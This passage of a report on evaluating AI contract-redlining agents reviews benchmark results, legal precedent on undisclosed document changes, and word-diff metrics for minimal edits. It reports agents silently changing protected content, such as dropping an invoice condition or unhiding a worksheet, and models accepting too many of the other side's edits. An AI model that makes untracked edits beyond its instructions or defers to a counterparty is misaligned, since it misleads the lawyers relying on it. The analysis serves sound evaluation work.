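A benchmark can avoid much of this by controlling how edits enter the document. In *FilingLoop*, a 2026 benchmark of corporate disclosure work, agents submit each edit as a record with the text to find, its replacement and the review comments that prompted it. A controller applies the records in order, so anyone can rebuild the new draft from the original. This doesn't help when an agent writes its own Word file, as the tools described earlier do.

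### How often agents change what they should leave alone

There are no published figures for how often agents make silent edits in redlines. The nearest large test is OfficeEditBench, which has 170 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports results for three commercial agents, frozen on September 26. Each task specifies required updates and protected content, and an output passes the strict test only if it passes every check on both.

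In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January with two digits swapped. The agent has to correct the total in the workbook and on the slides that use it, without changing the raw source records.

Each of the 50 easy tasks is a small edit to one file. The 70 medium tasks involve edits that affect content elsewhere, sometimes in a second file. Each of the 50 hard tasks has a workbook, a slide deck and a Word document of 86 to 104 pages, plus evidence files that the agent must use to decide which changes someone has approved.

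| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, strict passes out of 50 | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium, strict passes out of 70 | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard, strict passes out of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, average partial score out of 100 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 51.3 |

In the hard tier, among outputs with all three files readable, Word documents failed the check on text outside the requested edits in 34 of 46 outputs from WorkBuddy, 45 of 50 from Doubao and 49 of 49 from Codex. Protected spreadsheet cells or formulas failed their check in 33, 44 and 35 of the same outputs, respectively. No hard output passed overall. Damage to protected content wasn't the only reason, since none of them completed all the required updates.

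Some of Codex's 49 failures may be minor, because one changed word is enough to fail the check and Wu and Wu did not have people judge how serious the differences were. They also found on inspection that some checks were too strict. One rejected an exact electricity figure because the reference answer had rounded it. Another treated a new spreadsheet row as an unauthorised change although the request included it. WorkBuddy's operator also said that renumbered style identifiers, which a reader would never see, caused five failures on easy Word tasks, but this can't be determined from the stored records.

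Other failures involved real, unrequested changes. In all eight easy tasks that Codex failed, it made the requested edit but left a previously hidden worksheet visible. In a medium task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to thirty days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first submit a compliant invoice, which a grader checking only for "thirty days" would have missed.

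Wu and Wu also tested the checker on files they made by taking a correct output for each easy task and adding one unrelated change. The strict test rejected all 50 files, but their average partial score was 90 out of 100, because the scoring gives 70 points to the requested edit and only 10 to leaving everything else alone. If a benchmark scored contracts this way, a redline that made the requested edit but also silently removed a liability cap could still get 90 percent.

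Wu and Wu did not give the three products matched budgets or a uniform rule on retries, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. The 50 hard tasks also reuse four sets of source files, so they are less varied than 50 tasks with separate files would be.

OfficeEditBench compares the final content with the starting files, so a requested edit can pass whether or not the agent tracked it. For a redline, a grader also needs the reject-all comparison, because Wexler can see and reject an unwanted change that was tracked, but may sign the document without noticing one that wasn't.

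### Damage that builds up over many edits

A second study, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), tested how well 19 models edit the same document repeatedly. The models received pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them back in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so a grader can compare the output with the original and doesn't need a separate reference answer. The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields.

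After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. After a single round trip, which is closer to one turn of a redline, all three scored between 94 and 97.

Most of the damage came from a few large errors. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, while others were nearly perfect. Most of the loss in the weaker models was missing content, but in the strongest it was mostly content that was present but wrong, which is harder to notice. A grader that samples a few clauses could easily miss errors like these, so the comparison should cover the whole document.

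Laban and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of how similar two documents were. Neither it nor the other general-purpose measures they tried explained more than 25 percent of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built comparison programs. That is a good reason to use code to find silent edits and to use an LLM judge, if at all, to decide whether a difference matters.

These percentages don't predict how a current agent will do on a contract. The documents were plain text, not Word files, and many tasks restructured the whole document, which is harder than changing a payment term. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. Laban and colleagues note fast progress, with scores rising from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Giving four of the models basic tools for files and code lowered their scores by 6 points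 on average, but the setup was deliberately simple. An agent that inserts tracked changes at chosen places has far fewer chances to corrupt the rest of the text than one that rewrites the whole document.

### What a silent edit can cost

The classic American case involves John Hand, a lawyer who lost his job at the retailer Dayton-Hudson in February 1982. According to the 1985 opinion of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the company offered him $38,000 to give up any claims against it and handed him a release to consider. Hand typed his own version, which gave up all claims "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". He brought it to a meeting on March 19, where he and the company's agent signed it.

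Apart from the new limits, the two documents were identical. Hand had even used the same type and model of typewriter, according to a case brief, *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*. He later sued on the two claims he had kept, age discrimination and breach of contract, and said in an affidavit that he had meant to "turn the tables" on the company.

The court held unanimously that Hand had committed fraud by not telling the company about his changes. The company's failure to read the new document was no defense. The majority also upheld an order rewriting the release to match what the company thought it was signing, which blocked both claims. A concurring judge doubted that Michigan law allowed the rewriting but accepted the result, partly because Hand had never offered to return the $38,000.

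Hand was acting for himself, but bar guidance applies similar reasoning to lawyers acting for clients. In *Failure to disclose material alteration of document by lawyer* (1996), the Illinois State Bar Association considered a lawyer who retyped a railroad's general release so that it covered only one injury, then returned it signed without comment. The association concluded that he was entitled to narrow the release but had a duty to point out the change. It called his silence "sharp practice" at the very least, and possibly deceit.

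The Nassau County Bar Association in New York reached a similar view in 2015 about lawyers who slip their own terms into standard printed forms. It said they need not point out obvious changes, and it did not treat trivial or careless changes as dishonest. A visible tracked change should normally be obvious enough to need no covering note.

California's opinion is the closest to an AI agent's mistake, because it covers a redline that is wrong by accident. A seller's lawyer cuts the sum tied to a non-compete clause from $2 million to $1, which makes the clause worthless, and the redline does not show the change. Under the final text, reproduced in Ezel's *CABAR 2013-05-20*, the lawyer has done nothing unethical before he discovers the defect. If he then keeps quiet, that "might be" deceit, active concealment or fraud, depending on the facts. The State Bar of California's earlier draft treated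 silence after the discovery as deceit outright.

By that reasoning, Hadley would not be acting dishonestly if her agent made a silent edit and she sent the file without knowing. Once she found out, she would have to consider telling Wexler, and if her client forbade it, she might have to withdraw. If she runs the reject-all test before sending the file, she can find the silent edit and track it.

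## How can a grader judge whether the edits are the right ones?

A redline can pass every check on tracking and authorship and still contain the wrong edits. Most contract edits have more than one acceptable answer, but some have only one. For example, Hadley's playbook specifies sixty days, so an agent that asks for forty-five has made a mistake unless someone authorised it.

Suppose Wexler's draft also limits the supplier's liability to three months' fees. Hadley's playbook tells her to ask for twenty-four months, settle for twelve if she must, and refuse anything lower. She could ask for twenty-four, go straight to twelve to save a round of negotiation if her client wants to sign this week, or ask for twenty-four for data breaches and twelve for everything else. A good lawyer might choose any of these. In its write-up of RedlineBench, micro1 calls redlining "closer to poker than to math",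 and here the choice depends on how badly Wexler's client needs the sale and how much patience it has left, neither of which Hadley can learn from the contract.

### Three ways to grade substance

A grader can compare the agent's redline with a reference redline that a lawyer wrote for the same task. It can check the redline against a rubric. Or it can show a judge two redlines without saying who made them and ask which is better.

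The table applies all three to the liability cap. The reference redline sets the cap at twenty-four months' fees, and the rubric's only criterion for it is "raises the cap to at least twelve months' fees". In the last column, the judge compares the agent's redline with the reference.

| What the agent does with the cap | Reference match | Rubric | Blind preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for twenty-four months | pass | pass | tie |
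| Asks for twelve months | fail | pass | depends on the judge |
| Asks for twenty-four for data breaches, twelve for the rest | fail | pass | depends on the judge |
| Asks for ten years' fees | fail | pass | probably loses |
| Leaves it at three months | fail | fail | loses |

Strict matching fails two redlines that a lawyer could defend. The rubric passes both, but whoever wrote the criterion didn't anticipate a demand for ten years' fees, so the rubric passes that too, even though Wexler will refuse it. The judge will probably notice that the demand is absurd, but the verdict on the two defensible redlines depends on who is judging.

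**Reference answers.** Matching edits to a reference answer works best when the instruction leaves little choice, and graders usually make the matching less strict by splitting the reference into separate points. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, is an early example. Law firms supplied 20 redlining questions with ideal answers, and most questions asked for a specific change to a single clause. A language model marked the responses on 69 checks. Lawyers passed 79.7 percent of the checks, and Vincent AI, a tool from the legal technology company vLex, passed 53.6 percent. The report gives two figures for Harvey's assistant, 65.0 percent in the summary table and 59.4 percent in the discussion. The second is probably right, because it equals 41 of 69 checks and no whole number of checks gives 65.0 percent.

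The tools did well when they got the clause and the standard wording as plain text, but worse with marked-up documents. One question came with a PDF redline with a clause added on page 11. The lawyers found it easily, Harvey's assistant listed it along with many changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI responded with a request for the original and amended versions. These results are mainly of historical interest because the tools are nearly two years old and Vals AI tested only their general assistants, not the redlining features that both companies also sold.

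**Rubrics.** With a rubric, the lawyer writes down what matters and leaves the rest open. Some rubrics are the same for every task. The contract software company LegalOn passes a revision only if it follows the instruction, preserves the meaning and is grammatical. *GPT-5.5 Takes a Step Forward* (Melli, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 87.5 percent of 200 examples and GPT-5.4 passed 85.0 percent, a difference of five examples. In one example, the models were asked to replace "shall continue indefinitely" with a fixed term. GPT-5.4 wrote "until [X] years from the Effective Date", where GPT-5.5 correctly used "for" instead of "until". Criteria like these suit a tool that a lawyer tells what to change. Judging whether the lawyer should have asked for the change takes a rubric written for the particular deal.

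**Blind preference** doesn't require anyone to define a good redline in advance. The best comparison of this method with rubrics is *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 51 practising lawyers to grade work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three outputs for each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. On a given task, each lawyer either scored the three outputs with a rubric written by legal experts or picked the better output in each pair. The study then checked which method ranked the outputs in the intended order.

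In single comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level output 66.9 percent of the time, while the rubric scores put it ahead 54.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers pooled the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. These correlations overstate the difference, because with only three levels a single swap between neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, and pooling turns a modest but steady preference into a nearly perfect order. Preferences were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for rubric scores. One reason the rubrics did badly is that about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

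Length explains much of the result. The better outputs were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker ones to make them the longer of the two and asked lawyers to judge again. They estimate that about 66 percent of the preference advantage over chance is associated with length. Without that share, the win rate would be about 56 percent, hardly better than the rubrics, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Extra length can mean extra analysis in a legal memo, but in a redline it often means that someone has rewritten a clause that needed two new words, so a judge who favours longer work will tend to favour the worse redline. Only two of the 30 tasks involved drafting for a transaction, one of them a request to make an indemnity clause more favourable to the client, so the study provides little evidence about redlines either way.

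LegalOn has combined preferences with reference matching to judge contract edits. Lewis (2025) reports in *GPT-5.1* that the model beat GPT-5 in 67 percent of comparisons and GPT-4.1 in 57 percent, on roughly 300 prompts. A model won if its revision was closer to the one LegalOn's own attorneys wrote, so a twelve-month cap would still lose if the attorney had written twenty-four. The figures also suggest that GPT-4.1 would have beaten the newer GPT-5 about 60 percent of the time, if win rates combine as ranking formulas normally assume.

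LLM judges comparing two answers tend to favour the one shown first. To counter this, LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), which compares contract reviews rather than redlines, shows the judge every pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same review wins both times. LegalOn's own product ranked first, but it checked each guideline separately, while the rival models received the whole list at once.

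A preference comparison produces a winner even when both agents make the same mistake, such as leaving the cap at three months' fees. Controlling the order in which the grader sees their edits doesn't fix this.

### RedlineBench

RedlineBench uses rubrics, and its design partly allows for more than one good answer. It simulates three deals between AgentCo, a young company that sells AI software for human resources, and larger customers. In the first, AgentCo marks up a contract template from a customer, LargeCo. In the second, LargeCo marks up AgentCo's template. The third deal is about ten times larger, and AgentCo has been told it must win it. The customer, GiantCo, sends a services agreement that doesn't suit software, and AgentCo has to adapt it without marking it up so heavily that it endangers the deal.

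The two sides alternate over four turns, and the agent takes one of those turns. It gets the contract as the attorneys have left it, a brief on the deal, and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's. There are 140 runnable tasks.

Several attorneys open each deal independently, and others respond to the different versions, so the negotiations branch. At each step the attorney writes both a redline and a rubric of the decisions that mattered most. A model's score on a single turn, such as the second turn of the first deal, therefore draws on more than one attorney's view of what to do. The rubric criteria fall into five groups. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models micro1 tested.

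| Dimension | A typical fault | Share of criteria | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal correctness | Adds a term that conflicts with another clause | 25.7% | 44.2–49.0% |
| Commercial context | Goes over a budget cap in the instructions | 33.4% | 44.7–51.5% |
| Negotiation quality | Concedes a key term too easily | 17.0% | 41.2–50.9% |
| Counterparty acceptance | Proposes something the other side will never accept | 10.2% | 45.4–57.1% |
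| Deal closing | Prolongs the markup with minor edits | 13.7% | 82.5–86.2% |

After the three LLM judges vote, the overall score is a plain average over the twelve combinations of deal and turn. This keeps turns with many criteria from dominating. It also gives the first turn a quarter of the total weight, although that turn has only 14.7 percent of the criteria.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Overall |
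|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.3% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.6% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 44.4% |

The ranking depends heavily on the first turn. More than half of GPT-5.5's lead over Fable 5 comes from that turn, and on the other three turns alone Opus 4.8 would be slightly ahead of Gemini. Fable's figures are less certain because the researchers ran it only once before losing access, while they ran the other models three times.

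micro1 also found that every model did worse when it acted for AgentCo than when it acted for the customer. It explains this by the difficulty of the vendor's position, since AgentCo has to protect its terms from a weak bargaining position without slowing the deal down. The order of play accounts for most of the gap. AgentCo opens in two of the three deals, so it gets two of the three first turns, on which every model scores badly. The last column shows how far behind AgentCo would be if a model did equally well for both sides on any given turn.

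| Model | Reported gap | Gap from the order of play alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.4 points | 6.6 points |

AgentCo's opening turns may also be harder than LargeCo's, which would by itself lower the first-turn averages. Three deals are too few to separate the two effects. A benchmark that had each side open equally often would avoid the problem.

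### Do low first-turn scores show poor judgment?

According to micro1, models do badly on the first turn because they can't tell which issues matter. As evidence, it measures consensus among the attorneys by grouping criteria that concern the same part of the contract and push in the same direction. A group scores higher if more attorneys raised the point, gave it more weight and agreed on the direction. Consensus is strongest on the first turn, for example on fees in the second deal and on limitation of liability in the third. As consensus rises, the models' scores gradually fall to between 30 and 40 percent.

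The models do no better on issues that several attorneys raised than on issues that only one raised. This is fair evidence that first-turn rubrics don't merely reward one lawyer's choice of issues, since if they did, the models should score higher where attorneys agreed.

But the criteria with the most consensus come largely from first turns, so the two findings may reflect the same effect. Anything that makes a clean draft hard for a model would also lower its scores on high-consensus criteria. To separate the two findings, micro1 would have to compare high- and low-consensus criteria within the first turn.

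The attorneys may also agree less than the measure suggests. An attorney who wants a liability cap of twelve months' fees and one who wants twenty-four are placed in the same group because both want to raise the cap. An agent that proposes eighteen has found the right issue and moved the cap in the right direction, but it could fail both attorneys' criteria if each requires that attorney's exact figure. A rubric could show that the agent failed only on the terms if it had separate criteria for whether the agent changed the clause, whether the change went in the right direction and whether the new terms were acceptable.

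Some models may stop editing too early. The attorneys made 29.5 redlines per task on average, while GPT-5.5 made 27.0, Fable 5 made 21.6, Gemini made 15.1 and Opus 4.8 made only 10.8. The first-turn scores follow the same order, but this could be a coincidence, since there are only four models and the redline counts cover all turns. Even so, an agent that makes a third as many edits as the attorney will miss many of the attorney's points, however well it chooses its edits. Stopping early does not easily explain GPT-5.5's result, since it made nearly as many redlines as the attorneys and still scored only 30.3 percent on the first turn.

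The most useful missing number is how well the attorneys would score on each other's rubrics. Each rubric follows its author's own redline, so the author would pass almost everything, but that wouldn't show how another attorney would do. The branching design already provides the redlines needed for this comparison, because several attorneys opened the same deal. If they averaged 40 percent on a colleague's first-turn rubric, GPT-5.5 would look respectable, whereas an average of 80 percent would make it hard to avoid micro1's conclusion that models fall well short of attorneys.

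Experienced lawyers don't always get high marks from other lawyers. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) describes a study, designed by the legal AI company Ivo, in which three attorneys scored reviews of 19 contracts without knowing who had produced each review. A lawyer from one of the largest American firms averaged 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo had an obvious interest in the ranking, but the lawyer's score is a useful baseline. Someone who saw only Claude's 3.50 might have assumed that a competent lawyer would get eight or nine.

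The results so far show that the models tested in June missed or mishandled points that several attorneys would have raised on a clean draft. They don't show how much of this came from choosing the wrong issues, getting the terms wrong or making too few edits.

### Accepting too much

From the second turn on, the agent also has to respond to the other side's redlines. It passes some criteria by accepting a particular edit and others by pushing back. The models passed 80 to 99 percent of the "accept" criteria but only 6 to 50 percent of the "reject" criteria, depending on the model and the turn. Opus 4.8 had the widest gaps. On the second turn of the third deal, it passed 98 percent of the "accept" criteria and 6.6 percent of the "reject" criteria. Its average of 52.3 was close to the 50 that an agent would get by accepting every edit.

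The third deal is a poor test of this because its instructions push the agent towards agreement. The gap was smaller in the other two deals, whose instructions don't favour agreement, but it was still large. micro1 calls this a "yes-man" posture and suggests that training may have made the models too agreeable.

An agent that overlooks edits could get some of the same scores. Suppose Hadley's agent never considers Wexler's sentence about late-payment interest. The insertion stays in the file, just as it would if the agent had read it and decided that two percent was fine. If the grader treats untouched edits as accepted, the agent will pass the "accept" criteria for the edits it ignored and fail the "reject" criteria. Opus 4.8's low number of redlines fits this explanation at least as well as it fits an eagerness to please.

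Grading an unedited file would show how much credit an agent can get for doing nothing. If half the criteria on a later turn called for acceptance, the unedited file could score 50 percent, close to what the real models got. On the first turn it would score almost zero, because there is nothing to accept. The real mix of criteria may differ, but the jump in scores after the first turn, which micro1 takes as a sign that models respond better than they initiate, could come partly from credit for changes the agent left in place.

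The same problem explains the high scores for deal closing. Many of those criteria test whether the agent accepted or kept an edit that it shouldn't contest, and Opus 4.8 ranked first on them with 86.2 percent, despite ranking last overall. micro1 warns against reading these scores as skill at closing deals. Reporting the "accept" and "reject" results separately, as micro1 does elsewhere, is more informative than a combined score.

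According to Artificial Lawyer, Crosby also found that lawyers were better at finding new ways to reach a settlement, while the models tended to stick to their opening positions. An agent can do this and still accept too many of the other side's edits. For example, it can leave Wexler's interest sentence unchanged and repeat its demand for a higher cap in the same words, without offering to accept the sentence in exchange for the higher cap.

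### Making the agent write down its decisions

Neglect is easier to detect if the agent has to give a decision on every point. Some of the 500 contract tasks added to Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark on June 12, 2026 require this. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, give the example of a services agreement that has already gone back and forth several times. The other side now wants, among other things, larger credits for downtime, a right to terminate after a single bad month, a 50 percent early termination fee and a change of governing law to Delaware.

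The agent has the earlier drafts, the emails in which the parties made concessions, and a playbook listing what it may agree to on its own. It should accept the general caps on indemnities, since the two sides have converged on them. It should keep negotiating the service credits because they are within its authority. It should reject termination after one bad month as clearly unacceptable, and refer the governing law to a human because it is still contentious and linked to many other terms. It then produces a fourth-version redline for the other side and an internal issues list for its client.

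The issues list helps the grader tell whether the agent left a clause unchanged on purpose, which the redline alone can't show. If the agent leaves the indemnity cap alone and lists it as agreed, the grader knows that this was a decision. If the cap isn't on the list, the agent probably overlooked it. The grader can also check the list against the redline. If a point is listed as agreed but the redline changes it again, one of them is wrong.

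An agent could still play safe by referring every point to a human, so a rubric needs criteria for the points that the agent should have settled itself. Grupen and colleagues say their tasks measure both how well an agent negotiates and whether it recognises the limits of its authority.

*Redline Master Services Agreement Subsequent Turn*, a published task very close to this example, has 34 criteria and 11 source files, including three rounds of drafts, an email thread, a negotiation strategy memo and a fee spreadsheet. The agent must mark each point on its list as agreed or open, count them, and recommend which to escalate. In *Redline Saas Subscription Agreement First Turn*, which has 68 criteria, the agent must accept, reject or counter each change in a customer's markup, following the playbook and the client's instructions. In *Redline Advertising Agency Master Services Agreement Subsequent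 Turn*, which has 28 criteria, the agent must bracket open commercial points so that nobody mistakes a proposal for a settled term.

This paperwork narrows the range of acceptable answers. If an email shows that both sides settled on a twelve-month cap, a redline with a twenty-four-month cap is wrong. A rubric can therefore grade these edits much more reliably than it can grade the opening turn of a RedlineBench deal. The drawback is that the tasks test an agent's ability to find and apply other people's decisions more than its ability to make its own. Each task also covers a single step, which is specified in the instructions. Grupen and colleagues want later versions to make the agent decide whether to negotiate, escalate or walk away.

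Harvey has reported one set of results for newer models, from its own runs because the contract tasks had no public leaderboard. Kimi, which developed the Kimi K3 model, says that on August 20 Harvey introduced Tenet, a version of K3 with further training for legal work. Harvey reports that Tenet completed 20 percent more of the contract tasks than K3, a gain of two percentage points on 50 tasks kept out of training. This implies that K3 completed roughly 10 percent and Tenet roughly 12 percent, a difference of about one task. Harvey calls Tenet's result the best so far, but Tenet still failed nearly nine tasks in ten under all-pass scoring.

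Tenet also did substantially better than K3 on RedlineBench. This result may be more informative than the one on Harvey's own benchmark, because Harvey trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure as that benchmark but never on RedlineBench, which Crosby's attorneys shaped independently with their own rubrics. The separate "accept" and "reject" scores would be needed to tell whether the extra training made Tenet better at choosing issues, more likely to push back or just more thorough.

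## How can a grader measure whether an edit is minimal?

The retyped sentence in file (b) is slow to review, and later in a negotiation retyping can also reopen settled wording. By the third turn, Hadley and Wexler may have spent a week agreeing an indemnity clause. If Hadley's agent then retypes the clause to correct one cross-reference, all of it appears as new text under her name, and Wexler could treat it as open again. Changing only the cross-reference leaves the agreed words unmarked, so both lawyers can see that they are still agreed.

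Mondaq advises negotiators not to rephrase a clause to suit their own taste, because working with the other side's form saves time and preserves goodwill. *Tips for contract redlining to close more deals*, by the contract software company LinkSquares, describes poor redliners who replace whole sections with their own approved wording, even when they have no objection to the original idea. The other side then sees a page full of redlines, though the real differences may be small.

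### Counting the words that changed

The usual way to find the smallest edit between two texts is to look for their longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The thirty-day and sixty-day versions of the payment clause share nine words, "Customer shall pay each invoice within" and "days of receipt". Every other word is either a deletion from the old text or an insertion into the new one:

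```
words touched = old words + new words − 2 × shared words
              = 11 + 11 − 2 × 9
              = 4
```

A program can find the subsequence by filling in a grid with a row for each old word and a column for each new one. Each cell holds the number of words that the two texts share up to that point, starting from zero:

```
L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1             if old word i matches new word j
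        = max(L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1))   if it doesn't
```

For the middle of the payment clause, the grid looks like this:

| | within | sixty | (60) | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **within** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **thirty** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **(30)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **days** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives two shared words, so the edit touches 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 4 words, as before. The grid for a whole contract would be very large, so practical programs often use Myers' algorithm instead. It checks whether one text can be turned into the other with no edits, then with one, then with two, and stops at the first number that works. This is quick when the texts are nearly the same, as two drafts of a contract usually are. A grader can use wdiff, a free word-by-word comparison program from GNU, instead of writing a new one.

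Hadley's file (a) marks exactly the four words. File (b) marks all eleven old words and all eleven new ones, which makes 22, or 5.5 times as many as necessary.

That ratio depends on what the program counts. If it treats each punctuation mark as a separate word, file (b) has 28 marked words against the same minimum of four, and the ratio rises to 7. Counting characters gives 133 against 21, or 6.3. Separating the punctuation is usually safer, because otherwise "receipt." and "receipt," count as different words, and adding a phrase after one of them looks like a larger change than it is. A benchmark has to use the same unit for every agent.

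### Two ways to do too much

The final text of file (b) is exactly what Hadley's playbook requires, and only the markup is excessive. An agent can also make the mistake of rewording a clause that needed only a new number, for example by writing "Customer will pay all invoices no later than sixty (60) days after receipt." Wexler then has to consider whether "all invoices" differs in meaning from "each invoice", and whether "will" is as binding as "shall".

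A grader can tell over-marking from over-editing by counting three sets of words. Marked words are those inside the agent's tracked insertions and deletions. Changed words are those that differ in a fresh comparison of the text before and after the agent's edits. Needed words are those in the smallest edit that would do the job. The ratio of marked to changed words shows how much the agent over-marked, and the ratio of changed to needed words shows how much it over-edited.

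| Version of the payment clause | Marked | Changed | Needed | Marked ÷ changed | Changed ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two words replaced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Same sentence retyped | 22 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Reworded, marked word by word | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reworded and retyped whole | 24 | 16 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

The last version scores better than file (b) on the first ratio because so many of the words actually changed. Wexler would still much rather receive file (b), so a grader needs both ratios.

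Code can produce the first two counts without any legal judgment. On a clean draft, it compares the reject-all text with the accept-all text. If the draft already contains Wexler's tracked changes, it should instead compare the accept-all text of the file the agent received with that of the file the agent returned. Otherwise, Wexler's edits will count as the agent's. The tracking test has to come first, because an untracked edit has no marked words and would otherwise look like the most minimal edit in the file.

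The third count requires one or more lawyers. The playbook determines this count for the payment period, but a liability cap has more than one acceptable answer, so the grader can use the shortest reference edit that passes the rubric. Metrics for grammar correction similarly compare a system's edits with those of human editors.

One ratio for the whole document can also hide which edits are larger than necessary. Suppose an agent makes forty minimal edits of four words each, then retypes a 200-word clause to replace two words. The median edit has a ratio of 1, but the whole document has 560 marked words against 164 changed ones, a ratio of 3.4. A lawyer would want to know that one clause caused the high ratio.

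### When the shortest comparison misleads

Hadley's change to Wexler's interest rate replaces "two percent (2%)" with "one percent (1%)", which marks six words. The word "percent" appears in both, so the shortest possible edit marks only four and the agent gets a ratio of 1.5. No lawyer would object to her version. The shorter edit replaces "two" and "(2%)" separately, which is slightly harder to read.

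Programmers have the same problem with changes to code. *Myers diff in linear space* (2017) shows a comparison that is correct and as short as possible but mixes pieces of an old function with pieces of a new one, so a programmer can't see what the change was for. *Dissimilar*, a comparison library descended from one built for Google Docs in 2006, deals with this by discarding matches that are probably coincidental.

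A grader of contracts could use a simple version of that rule and let an agent mark one or two unchanged words between two edits without penalty. The interest edit then scores 1. File (b) stays at 5.5 because its unchanged words lie on either side of the edit rather than between two edits. The reworded and retyped clause drops from 1.5 to 1.2. The two-word limit is arbitrary, so it would be better to test it on attorneys' redlines before using it to grade agents.

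Using Word's own Compare function as a reference is risky because it may mark unchanged text as changed. A reader commenting at Adams Drafting complained that it often shows an entire paragraph as deleted and replaced when only a word or two has changed. In *comparing documents and paragraph breaks*, a question on a Microsoft forum, a copy-editor using a version older than Word 2016 reported that after a long paragraph was split, Compare sometimes showed everything after the break as deleted and reinserted, which hid the small corrections in that part. A grader that relied on such a comparison would not penalize an agent for retyping half a paragraph, because the reference would show the same deletion and reinsertion. The grader can avoid this by running its own comparison and treating a paragraph break as one more word.

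A longest common subsequence can't represent a move. If an agent moves a 200-word clause two pages down, the move counts as 400 changed words, 200 deleted and 200 inserted. The grader should look for passages that appear in both the deletions and the insertions, and report them as moves.

### What RedlineBench measured

RedlineBench, the simulated negotiations by Crosby and micro1, contains the only published comparison of edit sizes between lawyers and current models. It classifies a tracked change as inline if the change affects less than 30 percent of the paragraph, and as block if it affects more.

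The last two columns below are rough calculations from micro1's averages. They are exact only if it pooled all the edits before averaging.

| Who edited | Inline edits | Edits per touched paragraph | Characters per edit | Characters per touched paragraph | Touched paragraphs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 48.6% | 3.10 | 101 | 313 | 9.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.7% | 1.20 | 318 | 382 | 18.0 |
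| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 1.06 | 464 | 492 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.2% | 1.06 | 518 | 549 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 1.11 | 510 | 566 | 24.3 |

The models' edits were three to five times as long as the attorneys'. But an attorney typically made three short edits in a paragraph where a model made one long one, so the models marked only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much text in each paragraph they edited. A reviewer can still accept some changes and reject others more easily in the attorneys' version.

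If the calculated paragraph counts are right, Opus 4.8 edited about as many paragraphs as the attorneys did, so its low number of redlines may mean that it put several changes into one block rather than that it missed many of their points. It could still have picked the wrong paragraphs. GPT-5.5 marked up about two and a half times as many paragraphs as the attorneys.

The 30 percent threshold is hard to interpret for short clauses. Hadley's deletion of "thirty (30)" covers 16 percent of the characters in the payment clause, so it's an inline edit. If the deletion and the insertion count as one edit, they come to 31 percent of the original length, and the same change is a block edit. micro1 doesn't specify which way it counted. In a long clause, the threshold can miss unnecessary retyping. If an agent retyped an eleven-word sentence inside a 200-word paragraph, the edit would pass as inline,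 although it has the same fault as file (b).

A new clause presumably also counts as a block edit, because it fills a whole paragraph. That may be one reason more than half of the attorneys' edits were block edits, and it means that a score of 100 percent inline is not a sensible target. It is more useful to compare the score with the attorneys' score on the same turn of the same deal.

None of these measurements separates over-marking from over-editing. A 510-character edit by GPT-5.5 could be a new sentence that the deal required, a needless paraphrase, or an old paragraph retyped with one number changed. The third kind could come from the tools more than the model, since the agents edited through four scripts that came with the task. A script that replaces whole paragraphs would produce block edits however small the change. micro1 has the files, so it could run a fresh comparison on each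 output and report how much of the marked text actually changed.

micro1 suggests that models make block edits because they can't tell which issues matter, and adds that this needs more research. Its own results don't give the idea much support. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score and the highest score on the first turn, where choosing issues matters most, and it also relied most on block edits. With only four models, that could easily be chance.

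### Ivo's study and the assignment clause

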